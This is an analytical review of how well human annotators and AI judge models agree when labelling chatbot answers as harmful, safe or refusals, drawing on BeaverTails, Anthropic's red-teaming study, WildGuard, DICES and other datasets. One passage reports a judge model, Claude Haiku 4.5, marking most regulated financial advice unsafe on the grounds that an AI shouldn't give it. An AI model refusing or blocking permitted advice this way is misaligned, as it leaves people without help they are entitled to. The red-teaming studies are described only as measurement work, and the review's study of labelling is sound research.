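Annotators agreed on 81.7% of the safe-or-unsafe labels. For the rankings, agreement was 62.4% on helpfulness and 60.9% on harmlessness. If all three figures are for pairs of annotators, and the rankings were broken down into pairs of answers, kappa is about 0.63 for the safety labels, 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.22 for harmlessness.

The 60.9% agreement on harmlessness is oddly low given the instructions. Annotators could see whether each answer already had a "safe" or "unsafe" label, and had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe". If answers to the same question were no more alike in safety than answers to different questions, roughly half of all pairs would contain one safe and one unsafe answer, and the rule would determine their order. Annotators would then agree 75% of the time even if they ranked the other pairs at random.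 Perhaps most questions drew answers that were all safe or all unsafe. Annotators may also have seen different safety labels, or the 60.9% may count matches between whole rankings, in which case the kappa of 0.22 is wrong.

Ji and colleagues used BeaverTails to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a "cost model", which scores harmfulness. They trained both on an earlier version of the dataset with about 30,000 answers, each labelled by one annotator. The agreement figures come from the larger version, in which each answer has 3.34 annotators on average. These figures are the best available evidence about the labels used to train the two models, but the evidence is indirect.

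The gap between 0.63 and 0.22 matters for anyone who has only an agreement figure for safe-or-unsafe labels. Annotators apply those labels across the whole dataset, where questions range from mild to horrifying, so many answers are easy to tell apart. But a reward model has to rank answers to the same question. If someone asks how to hurt a neighbour's dog and both answers offer suggestions, annotators may all mark both unsafe and still disagree about which is worse.

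Ji and colleagues used both people and AI models to label PKU-SafeRLHF, the successor to BeaverTails, and credit this combination with making the labels more consistent. Neither the paper's introduction nor its account of the labelling process quantifies the improvement. Even a large improvement would be hard to interpret, because people who can see a model's suggestion may accept it and so agree with each other without judging the answer independently.

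### Yes-or-no judgements of harm

Anthropic measured agreement more directly in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. After each conversation with a chatbot, the attacker rated their own success on a five-point scale. For 1,000 conversations, three other annotators then rated how successfully the attacker had made the chatbot "say something bad".

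Fleiss's kappa among all four people was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to successful or unsuccessful, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The first increase is partly an effect of the statistic, since ordinary Fleiss's kappa counts a rating of 3 against a 4 as a complete mismatch. The second suggests that attackers saw their own work differently from onlookers. By a rough calculation, the kappa between an attacker and a reviewer was about 0.43. (The paper also describes the statistic as running down to minus infinity, but with four annotators it can't fall below −1/3.)

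Some of the disagreement may have come from the annotators' lack of expertise. The researchers point out that judging an answer about building a bomb or making methamphetamine takes knowledge of weapons or chemistry, and they weren't sure their annotators had it. An annotator who can't tell a working recipe from a useless one has to go by how dangerous the answer sounds.

*WildGuard* (2024) introduced a classifier for harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals, along with a test set of 1,725 prompts and answers. Each item was labelled in all three categories by three annotators. Fleiss's kappa was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for answer harm and 0.72 for refusal. The same people labelled the same items, so agreement on refusals was probably higher because of the question they were asked, although differences in how common the labels were could also have contributed.

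In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated the harm of prompts on a four-point scale. The researchers expected disagreement because they had picked prompts that a strong safety classifier got wrong. For 225 prompts with at least two annotators, kappa was 0.55 after they reduced the scale to harmful or safe. They note that people who disagreed usually differed by only one step, but a one-step difference between the two middle categories changes the label from safe to harmful. If the two labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that more than a fifth of annotator pairs disagreed about whether a prompt was harmful.

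*Aegis2.0* (2025) reports about 74% agreement on a dataset of 86,736 labels from 12 annotators, with at least three labels per conversation. If that figure refers to safe-or-unsafe labels, kappa would be 0.48 if half of them were "unsafe" and 0.19 if a fifth were.

### Refusals are easier to label than harm

Annotators in other studies also agree well about refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested whether a way of saving memory when running a model weakens its safety training. Annotators sorted 200 answers into "refuse" and "comply" and agreed on 95% of them, with a kappa of 0.89. They were instructed to count any answer that gave usable harmful assistance as compliance, even if it opened with a warning.

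*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used a harder set of items, which includes both unsafe requests and harmless ones that look similar. Three of its authors labelled the answers, and agreement between each pair ranged from 89.7% to 95.3%.

Annotators can usually recognise a refusal from its wording, without guessing how someone might use the answer. But as with the easier questions about moral dilemmas, high agreement doesn't make refusal a good substitute for the harder judgement of whether an output is safe, because a model can refuse a harmless request or give a safe and useful answer to a worrying one.

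### Which figures can be compared

The table gives the figures for human annotators. A tilde marks a kappa calculated from raw agreement, on the assumptions described above.

| Data | Question | Who was compared | Annotators per item | Raw agreement | Kappa | Trained a reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, about 320 comparisons | Which answer is more helpful, or more harmful? | Researchers with annotators | – | 63% | ~0.26 | Yes |
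| HH-RLHF-style test set, 500 comparisons | Which answer is less harmful? | Annotators, unanimous items only | 4 | 100% by selection | – | No, test only |
| InstructGPT, training group | Which answer is better overall? | Annotators | – | 72.6% | ~0.45 | Yes |
| InstructGPT, second group | Which answer is better overall? | Annotators | – | 77.3% | ~0.55 | No |
| BeaverTails | Which answer is less harmful? | Annotators | 3.34 on average | 60.9% | ~0.22 | Yes, an earlier version with one label per answer |
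| BeaverTails | Which answer is more helpful? | Annotators | 3.34 on average | 62.4% | ~0.25 | Yes, the same earlier version |
| BeaverTails | Is this answer safe? | Annotators | 3.34 on average | 81.7% | ~0.63 | Labels from the earlier version accompanied the harm rankings |
| Anthropic red teaming | How successful was the attack? (five points) | Attacker and reviewers | 4 | – | 0.32 | Not these ratings, but comparisons from such conversations did |
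| Anthropic red teaming | Was the attack successful? | Attacker and reviewers | 4 | – | 0.49 | As above |
| Anthropic red teaming | Was the attack successful? | Reviewers only | 3 | – | 0.55 | As above |
| WildGuard test set | Is the prompt harmful? | Annotators | 3 | – | 0.55 | No, tests classifiers |
| WildGuard test set | Is the answer harmful? | Annotators | 3 | – | 0.50 | No, tests classifiers |
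| WildGuard test set | Is the answer a refusal? | Annotators | 3 | – | 0.72 | No, tests classifiers |
| Aegis2.0 | Is the conversation safe? | Annotators | At least 3 | About 74% | – | No, trains classifiers |
| Paved with True Intents | Is the prompt harmful? | Annotators, borderline prompts | 2 or more | – | 0.55 | No, trains classifiers |
| KV cache study | Did the model refuse? | Annotators | 2 | 95.0% | 0.89 | No |
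| Refusal study | Did the model refuse? | Three authors | 3 | 89.7–95.3% | – | No |

Comparisons are safest within one dataset, because the annotators and items stay the same. It is therefore reasonable to compare the three WildGuard figures with each other, the two red-teaming figures for successful or unsuccessful attacks, and the two BeaverTails rankings. Agreement on the BeaverTails rankings differs by 1.5 points, which gives little reason to think that harmlessness is harder to rank than helpfulness.

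The similar agreement rates for HH-RLHF (63%) and BeaverTails (61%) measure different things. The HH-RLHF rate is agreement between researchers and annotators on a mixture of questions, while the BeaverTails rate is agreement among annotators on harm alone. The InstructGPT rates are for another question, so the fact that they are higher doesn't show that OpenAI had better annotators than Anthropic.

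In both the red-teaming study (0.55) and WildGuard (0.50), three people judged whether a chatbot's output was bad. But the red-teaming reviewers read whole conversations while the WildGuard annotators read single answers, and the share of harmful items may also have differed. The gap of 0.05 is too small to interpret. The 0.55 for prompts in *Paved with True Intents* is more impressive than the same figure for WildGuard's prompts, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause disputes.

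The word "safe" means different things in different datasets. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked existing labels against a single set of safety rules and changed some of the labels. In BeaverTails, a dangerous question paired with a refusal is labeled safe, because the pair as a whole poses no risk. The same pair would be labeled unsafe in datasets where labels are based on the user's intent. Most of *CourtGuard*'s changes to its BeaverTails sample came from such differences in definition, so two careful annotators following the two sets of instructions would disagree without either making a mistake.

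*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many took their criterion for a harmful answer from an earlier dataset, classifier or prompt without stating it. The paper also applied eight methods of judging harm to the same answers. The share of attacks judged successful depended on the method and the cutoff, and in one comparison, so did which model looked safer.

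### Models in place of annotators

Language models now do much of this labelling. The Aegis2.0 annotators judged each conversation as a whole, so an "unsafe" label didn't show whether the user or the chatbot was at fault. The researchers used a group of language models to decide whether the chatbot's answer was harmful. The 74% agreement was between people, so it doesn't cover the models' labels.

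*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tests how far six models from different companies agree when they label the same chatbot answers. Some of the answers responded to requests involving violence, crime or self-harm. Others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, or made decisions about people, such as estimating a credit score.

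| Question, English answers | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha | Regulated advice and decisions: raw agreement | Regulated advice and decisions: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | 92% | 0.60 | 74% | −0.04 |
| Is it a refusal? | 95% | 0.90 | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 81% | 0.52 | 82% | 0.13 |

The models agreed slightly less than chance would predict on whether regulated advice was safe. Much of the disagreement came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which seems to have applied a different rule from the others. It labelled most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice. If one model out of six labels 79% of answers unsafe and the other five label everything safe, raw agreement is 74%, the same as in the study, and alpha is −0.15. The study's alpha is a little higher, so the other models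 must have labelled some answers unsafe too.

The alpha of 0.40 for refusals in regulated advice is another case of a rare label lowering the statistic, since hardly any of the answers were refusals.

Differences in rules also explain some of the results in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026). The paper used three safety classifiers, LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, to label answers from five chatbots that could consult Wikipedia articles. Its headline Fleiss's kappa of 0.56 is for four sets of labels, but the fourth set came from a model that checked the answers' accuracy rather than their safety. The safety classifiers alone had pairwise kappas of 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47, which average 0.54.

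LlamaGuard and WildGuard were the pair with the kappa of 0.66, so ShieldGemma was the one that differed from the other two. It flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud, while the others flagged 15% and 16%. The researchers had it check for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and fraud doesn't fit neatly under any of these. It flagged 33% of answers about chemical weapons, far more than the other two did. Across all topics, the three classifiers flagged fairly similar shares, between 14% and 20%, so the totals alone wouldn't show these differences.

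These gaps also affect the final labels. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three classifiers flagged it. ShieldGemma almost never flagged fraud answers, so in practice an answer counted as unsafe only if both LlamaGuard and WildGuard flagged it. The vote flagged 13% of the fraud answers, fewer than either of those two classifiers did alone.

### Comparing models with people

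For *IndicSafe*, a test of chatbot safety in 12 South Asian languages, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Eighteen bilingual annotators then checked 3,000 of them. Kappa between the model and the annotators ranged from 0.56 for deliberately tricky prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions, and averaged 0.64. Two people labelling the same answers had a kappa of 0.67, so the model agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

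Judged against the human figure, that is a good result for the model. But the annotators' guidelines mirrored the instructions given to GPT-4o, so the study doesn't show that the model would match people who had their own idea of safety. In a separate check of 400 answers, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that the model had labelled 33 unsafe answers as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to tolerate harmful answers more often than to reject harmless ones.

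In other comparisons, agreement between models and people ranges from excellent to poor, depending largely on the task. *MME-Safety* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.90 between GPT-4o and human annotators on risk severity, but the human labels were majority votes, which vary less than one person's labels. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), models picked the safer of two answers, the format used for reward models. They matched people's choices only 62% to 71% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.24 to 0.42. For self-harm, every model matched them less than 60% of the time.

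Removing disputed items can make a model look better than the annotators it replaces. In the refusal study, WildGuard matched the human labels on 96.3% of answers, while pairs of annotators matched each other on at most 95.3%. The study concludes that WildGuard is at least as consistent with annotators as they are with each other. However, it scored WildGuard only on answers on which the annotators agreed. If this means all three agreed, the pairwise figures imply that the study left out between 10% and 13% of the answers, and that the annotators agreed with each other on 100% of the rest, compared with WildGuard's 96.3%.

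### Why agreement between models is not enough

Disagreement between models limits how well they can match people, because when two models give an answer different yes-or-no labels, at most one can match a person's label. The six models in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues disagreed on 26% of pairs for regulated advice, so on average they could match any one set of human labels on at most 87% of the answers.

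Even perfect agreement between models doesn't guarantee a minimum level of accuracy. Suppose a group of nurses would call 30 out of 100 answers harmful, and 10 of those are medical answers with a dangerous mistake that a layperson might miss. If three models each flag only the other 20, their kappa with each other is 1, but they all miss a third of the harmful answers.

Models can easily share a gap like this, because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's output. They can also respond to the same superficial features. *Safer or Luckier?* found that apologetic or long-winded phrasing affected models' safety verdicts. If several models prefer an answer that opens with an apology, they will agree on it even if the rest of it is harmful.

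A model's agreement with itself is no more reliable as a guide to whether its labels are right. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o Mini wrote all the answers and was also one of the six models that labelled them. It gave every piece of regulated advice the same safety label in all six languages. The study included no human labels, so it can't show whether that label was right. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that disagreed most with the others, may have been the closest to a financial regulator's judgment.

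## Finding out why annotators disagree

Suppose a chatbot explains to a user how to open a locked car without a key, and one annotator marks the answer safe while another marks it unsafe. One of them may have skimmed the answer or clicked the wrong button. The item may omit an earlier message in which the user said whose car it was. The instructions may forbid "help with crime" without making clear whether that includes information locksmiths also need. Or both annotators may have read everything carefully and still disagree on whether helping many locked-out drivers justifies helping a few thieves.

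All four causes lower kappa, but they need different fixes. Training doesn't change people's values, and a clearer rule does little if annotators aren't reading it. It helps to first separate random disagreement, which would not recur if the same people labelled the items again, from systematic disagreement, which would. Slips cause random disagreement, while differences in values or in how people read a rule cause systematic disagreement. Missing context can cause either, since an annotator might guess at the missing facts differently each time or always assume the worst.

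| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and inattention | The same people label the same items again | They contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other | Shorter sessions, feedback, more labels per item |
| Missing context | A new group labels the items with more context | Agreement rises | Supply the context, or drop the item |
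| An open rule | A new group labels the items under a rewritten rule | Agreement rises, mainly on cases that the new wording settles | Keep the clearer rule |
| Different values | Compare agreement within and between groups | People are consistent with themselves, and agree more within groups than between them | Keep the spread of labels, or decide openly whose view to use |

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) gives a similar list of causes, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on labelling projects. It adds a fifth cause, using the wrong kind of annotator, such as a language model in a task meant to record what people prefer. It also cites evidence that managers often treat all low agreement as error and refuse to pay the annotators. If the real cause is a vague rule, the next group of annotators will disagree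 just as much.

### Asking the same person twice

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had crowdworkers in the United States label 50 posts as offensive or not, then label the same posts again two weeks later. They chose posts that had divided earlier annotators. The 16 people who finished gave a post the same label both times in 74.4% of cases, while two different people agreed 68.3% of the time. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found that annotators agreed with themselves 74.5% of the time on hate speech.

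These two figures give a rough estimate of how often annotators really held different views. Let $w$ be the rate at which people contradict themselves and $b$ the rate at which two people contradict each other. If two annotators have the same settled view of a post, their labels differ at rate $w$. If their settled views differ, their labels differ at rate $1-w$. When a share $d$ of pairs have different settled views,

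$$b = (1-d)\,w + d\,(1-w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{b-w}{1-2w}$$

With $w = 0.256$ and $b = 0.317$, $d$ is about 0.13. Two annotators gave a post different labels almost a third of the time, but their settled views differed only about an eighth of the time. If they had contradicted themselves on 5% of posts, the same $b$ would give a $d$ of 0.30, which would suggest that the disagreement came from values or an open rule. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes that everyone is equally prone to slips on every post.

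Checking whether annotators repeat their own answers works for matters of taste too. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that nobody expects people to agree on the best ice cream flavour, but each person should give the same answer when asked twice.

Having people label the same posts again is less good at identifying the cause of random disagreement, because someone who changes their answer may have been careless or may be undecided about a borderline post. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed combining people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others. Posts with low agreement of both kinds would be ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled, and posts on which people agreed with themselves but not with others would be subjective. Of the 50 posts, 30% fell into the first group and 18% into the second. To test this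 scheme, two researchers classified the items in this and three other language tasks as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. The kappa between the two researchers was only 0.26 for the offensive posts, and across all four tasks their classifications had no significant relationship to the agreement figures.

Including some items with obvious answers would help distinguish careless annotators from undecided ones. Careless annotators get those items wrong as well, while undecided annotators change their answers only on hard items.

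The length of the gap also affects the result. If it is too short, the test measures memory. Two earlier studies found that consistency fell as the gap grew. Researchers seldom run the test. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported self-agreement in an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing.

The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly blamed slips on tiredness and on shortcuts such as reacting to keywords. Shorter sessions and feedback might fix these problems. Collecting more labels per item also helps, but only with mistakes that annotators make independently.

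### Adding context

To test whether missing context causes disagreement, a researcher can randomly assign annotators to see either the original item or a fuller version, such as the whole conversation about the locked car. Civil Comments would suit this test because its annotators could not see the comment each author was replying to. In a similar test with moral dilemmas, Shafiei and colleagues found that telling annotators the consequences of each option barely raised agreement.

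Context can also lower agreement. Ten annotators who all assume that the car belongs to the user may agree that the answer is safe, then disagree when they learn that the car belongs to the user's former partner. The lower figure would be more useful, because the earlier agreement was based on a guess.

Changing how much text annotators see may also change what the labels measure. One person Harvey and colleagues interviewed had looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Her team chose to label longer passages to increase agreement. But several references to a woman wanting sex could then count as one, even though hearing something five times probably affects a jury more than hearing it once.

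### Rewriting the rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts. The groups differed only in their instructions.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
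| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not help. Annotators who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those giving their personal views, so they probably fell back on their own opinions. The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, and differences in prevalence can't explain the increase. Calculated from the figures, the rarer label made up about 20% of labels in the first two groups and 17% in the group with detailed guidelines, which would tend to lower that group's kappa slightly.

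Detailed instructions don't always work this well. Precise definitions didn't help in Price and colleagues' pilots, and a rule for condescension may be harder to spell out than a rule for hate speech. Röttger and colleagues also tested only one set of guidelines on one set of posts.

A rise in agreement under a new rule also doesn't prove that the original problem was confusion, because annotators with different values can follow the same rule. To distinguish confusion from differing values, a researcher can ask annotators what the rule requires for each item and what they would decide themselves. If they agree on the first question but still disagree on the second, the new rule has produced agreement on the label, but the underlying dispute remains.

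Guidelines are easier to rewrite when the researcher knows which part caused the disagreement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guidelines they applied to each item. Suppose two annotators disagree about a request for help opening a locked car. If one cites a ban on helping with crime and the other cites permission to give practical advice, the guidelines need to specify which takes priority. If both cite the ban, they must disagree about how it applies.

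Repeated practice can also raise agreement, though the reason is less clear. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), people who knew Myanmar's politics labelled 100 posts a day for four days, at first in pairs that received the same posts. Average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93%. The annotators may have learned the rule or become better at predicting their partners' labels, or later batches may have contained fewer hateful posts, which would also raise raw agreement. Repeating an early batch at the end, with new annotators as a comparison, would help to separate these explanations.

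### Comparing groups

The test for differences in values compares agreement within groups of annotators with agreement between groups. If kappa is 0.40 within each of two groups and the groups are interchangeable, kappa between them should also be about 0.40. If it is 0.15 instead, the groups differ systematically, though the cause could be their knowledge or how they read the instructions rather than their values.

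Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, use this comparison, called cross-replication reliability, to check whether different annotators would label a dataset similarly. They analysed nine datasets with repeated rounds of labelling. None concerned harm, but they show that low agreement can have very different consequences. In one task, 15 people decided which concepts were relevant to a news video. Alpha was only 0.25 to 0.44, yet when the researchers repeated the task months later, the share of annotators choosing each concept correlated with the earlier share at 0.85 or more. Annotators also agreed about as much with people from other rounds as with people in their own.

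Averaging largely explains the high correlations, as it did for the Wikipedia labels. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.92 for the average of 15 labels with an alpha of 0.43.

In another task, people in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest identified emotions in videos of faces, and the results correlated poorly between cities. These low correlations don't necessarily show a cultural difference, because each city supplied only two annotators per video. Agreement between annotators was 0.25 in Mexico City and 0.23 in Kuala Lumpur, so the two cities' average labels could correlate at only about 0.39 even if people in both saw faces in exactly the same way. Comparing individual labels within and between cities, instead of averages, avoids this problem.

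### The Specialized Rater Pools study

The largest comparison of this kind for toxicity is Jigsaw's Specialized Rater Pools dataset, which supplied the 25,500 comments on which Dutta and colleagues calculated their low alphas. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited three pools of annotators in the United States: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people in neither group. Five people from each pool labelled every comment. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither.

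Annotators rated toxicity on a four-point scale from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic), with 0 for unsure, and the other qualities on three-point scales. The researchers counted how often two pools' average scores for a comment differed by at least one point. They also calculated odds ratios, which compare how likely two pools were to apply a label across the whole dataset. A ratio below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply it.

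| Label | Comments on which control and African American pools differed by a point or more | Comments on which control and LGBTQ pools differed by a point or more | Odds ratio, control to African American | Odds ratio, control to LGBTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 12.4% | 12.5% | 0.986 | 0.957 |
| Insult | 8.5% | 8.5% | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Identity attack | 5.7% | 6.2% | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Profanity | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.954 | 0.957 |
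| Threat | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.714 | 0.820 |

For toxicity, the pools differed on an eighth of the comments but had odds ratios close to 1. With an odds ratio of 0.957, if 20% of the LGBTQ pool's ratings were toxic, about 19.3% of the control pool's would be. The odds ratio measures only an average tendency, and the pools differed in both directions, so their differences offset each other.

In one of the paper's examples, four of five control annotators marked the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, and no LGBTQ annotators did. In another, all five LGBTQ annotators but no control annotators found a comment toxic for calling homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. Across both comments, the control pool gave four toxic labels out of ten and the LGBTQ pool gave five, so the totals were nearly equal even though the pools disagreed almost completely about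 each comment.

Threats show the opposite pattern, with larger relative differences between the pools but few comments on which they were far apart. Because the "threat" label is rare, even a large relative difference affects few comments. If 2.8% of the African American pool's labels were "threat", an odds ratio of 0.714 would put the control pool at 2.0%. A one-point gap was also easier to reach on the toxicity scale, which spans three points, than on the threat scale, which spans two.

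The 12% figure probably exaggerates the effect of identity, because five people are a small sample of any group and some of the gaps between pools must be due to chance. Suppose that 30% of people in every pool would call a comment toxic and the rest would call it not toxic. Two random groups of five from the same pool would still differ by at least one point in 8% of cases. The rate would be 11% for a comment that splits people evenly and 1% for one that only 10% find toxic.

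Goyal and colleagues also found that 71% of the comments with large gaps between pools mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those with no gap. But two thirds of the whole sample came from comments that mention one of the two identities, so 71% is only slightly more than a random selection would give. A better test would use individual labels to compare agreement within each pool with agreement between pools. The researchers have published the labels, so anyone could run this test.

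There is good evidence that the pools differed on average in how they applied some labels, particularly threats. These differences were mostly small, like the demographic effects in Social Chemistry 101. The example comments suggest larger differences, but the researchers picked them from the 100 comments with the largest gaps. Goyal and colleagues recommend having members of a group label comments that mention it. This would make misunderstandings less likely, though a pool's average can still hide disagreement within the group.

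### Agreement within groups in DICES

Five annotators per pool is too few to show what a group thinks of a single comment. *DICES Dataset*, by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), has far more labels per item. Its US part has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each of 123 annotators answered 16 safety questions about every conversation. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of annotators in 12 groups, defined by three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. They removed 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

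The group with the highest internal agreement depended on the statistic used. Latine annotators had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than other groups, but the share of people choosing the most popular answer was highest among White annotators and lowest among multiracial annotators. The second measure does not correct for chance, so a group that labels nearly everything safe will score high on it. Neither measure shows whether groups differ from each other, because two groups with equally high internal agreement can give the same labels or opposite ones.

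The scoring may also have turned occasional mistakes into large disagreements. The researchers counted a conversation as unsafe if an annotator answered "yes" to any of the 16 questions. An annotator who wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time, independently, would mark 28% of safe conversations as unsafe. The scoring could also count two annotators as agreeing that a conversation was unsafe when they had answered "yes" to different questions.

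Safety experts at the company labelled the same conversations, and the crowd's majority vote differed from the experts' label on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". With so many votes per conversation, random slips can't explain much of the gap. The experts also write the company's safety guidelines, so they may have been applying a rule that the crowd didn't know or didn't agree with. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences from errors and poor task design needs more work.

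### Annotators' written reasons

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, studied annotators' comments to find out why they disagreed. They had 637 people each rate the harmfulness of about 50 AI-generated images and invited them to comment. Many of the 5,372 comments suggest that annotators were answering a different question from the one the researchers had asked.

Some annotators judged the text prompt that had produced the image, though they had been told to concentrate on the image. One wrote that the image was harmless but that the prompt "definitely" was not. Others treated technical flaws as harm; one thought a distorted face was "indicative of pain". Annotators also filled in missing facts. One found an image scary "without knowing it is paint" and expected most viewers to assume it was blood. Two annotators with the same values could rate that image differently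 if one saw paint and the other saw blood.

The researchers asked annotators separately how harmful each image was to them and how harmful others would find it. On scales from 0 to 4, White annotators averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black annotators averaged 1.09 and 1.23. If a question asks only whether an image is harmful, each annotator has to choose between these two meanings, and the resulting disagreement comes from an unclear rule rather than a difference in values. The paper's agreement scores were higher for harm to others (0.658) than for harm to themselves (0.568), although the researchers state the reverse in the text.

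Women rated the images as more harmful to themselves than men did (0.98 against 0.77). The gap between ratings of harm to self and harm to others was also smaller for women than for men. This difference hardly changed when the researchers left out sexual and gender-related images, so it doesn't seem to come from women reacting to pictures of women.

Wang and colleagues also found slightly lower agreement on images whose comments expressed concern about care or purity, two themes from moral foundations theory. This is weak evidence that moral values caused the disagreement. GPT-4o identified the themes, and in a check against human labels, only 31% of its purity tags were correct. The comments may also not represent all annotators, since a third wrote none.

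### Inferring the rule each annotator follows

People can't always explain their own decisions accurately, and asking them to takes time. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead inferred each annotator's working rule from their labels. They used AI models to compile a list of concepts, such as ammunition or a chatbot changing the subject, and to mark which ones appeared in each item. Then they fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. The model classifies an item as safe unless certain concepts, or combinations of them, appear. Comparing two annotators' fitted rules shows where they seem to differ.

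To check the method, the researchers had GPT-4o label items as two annotators, one who considered weapons safe and one who considered drugs safe. The fitted rules recovered this difference.

Oesterling and colleagues also had five language models label BeaverTails answers in the category for drugs, weapons and banned substances. Pairs of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the items, which would be a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 if half the labels were "unsafe". The researchers expect people to disagree more often. However, Ji and colleagues reported 81.7% agreement among people across all of BeaverTails. That is 18.3% disagreement, which is within the models' range.

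The fitted rules are only approximate. They predicted the five models' BeaverTails labels incorrectly 17 to 29% of the time, which is about as often as the models conflicted with each other, or more. A large difference between two fitted rules, such as drugs versus weapons, can still show up clearly, but a subtle one may be an error in the fit.

On DICES, the method suggested three reasons why individual annotators disagreed with the experts. Some marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had said, even if the chatbot's reply was harmless. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. A third group objected to follow-up questions that invited the user to continue a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them.

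Oesterling and colleagues treat the first reason as a failure to follow the task, and it matches the confusion between prompts and images that Wang and colleagues found. The instructions may have contributed, because annotators were supposed to judge the chatbot's last reply, but Aroyo and colleagues describe the harm question as being about whether the *conversation* contains harmful content. The analysis also used all 123 annotators, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so part of the pattern may come from people who weren't paying attention.

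It is just as hard to tell whether annotators disagree because a rule is unclear or because their values differ. In one conversation, a user claims that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replies warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Most Millennial annotators considered this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues present this as a difference in values between generations, but it is another case of the chatbot changing the subject, and elsewhere they attribute disagreement over such cases to an unclear policy. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to add a rule about changing the subject to the instructions and measure agreement again, but writing that rule would require deciding which generation was right.

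### One rule or a range of views

Röttger and colleagues call labelling prescriptive if annotators must apply one written rule, and descriptive if they are supposed to give their own views. They do not recommend either approach for every purpose, but they think dataset builders should choose one and say which.

The best argument for a single rule is that somebody has to decide what a product does. A chatbot can't both explain how to open the locked car and refuse, and its developer may want the same treatment for everyone who asks. A written rule also makes disagreement useful for quality control, because disagreement then means someone misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap. Outsiders can read the rule and object to it. If annotators follow their own judgement, the developer still ends up with a policy, but it is unwritten and depends on who was working that day.

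In practice, no rule covers every case. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, and long guidelines take time to learn and apply. The people who write the rules also have a great deal of power, and they may overlook those the rules affect most.

The best reason to record a range of views is that people sometimes really disagree, as with the MultiPref pair about a video game coup, and a single label hides this. If 40% of people consider an answer harmful, a developer should know that before deciding whether to allow it. Individual labels can also show which group objects and which items nearly everyone agrees on. A developer who keeps them can still combine them into a single label later, but can't recover them if only the combined label was saved.

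A range of labels represents a range of opinion only if the annotators represent the population and paid attention. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens or hundreds of annotators to represent people's beliefs about each item, so three crowdworkers per item are far too few. One study they mention had 641 annotators but covered only 15 items. Once researchers invite disagreement, they can no longer treat low agreement as a sign of poor work, so they need to detect mistakes by using test items or checking whether annotators label the same item consistently.

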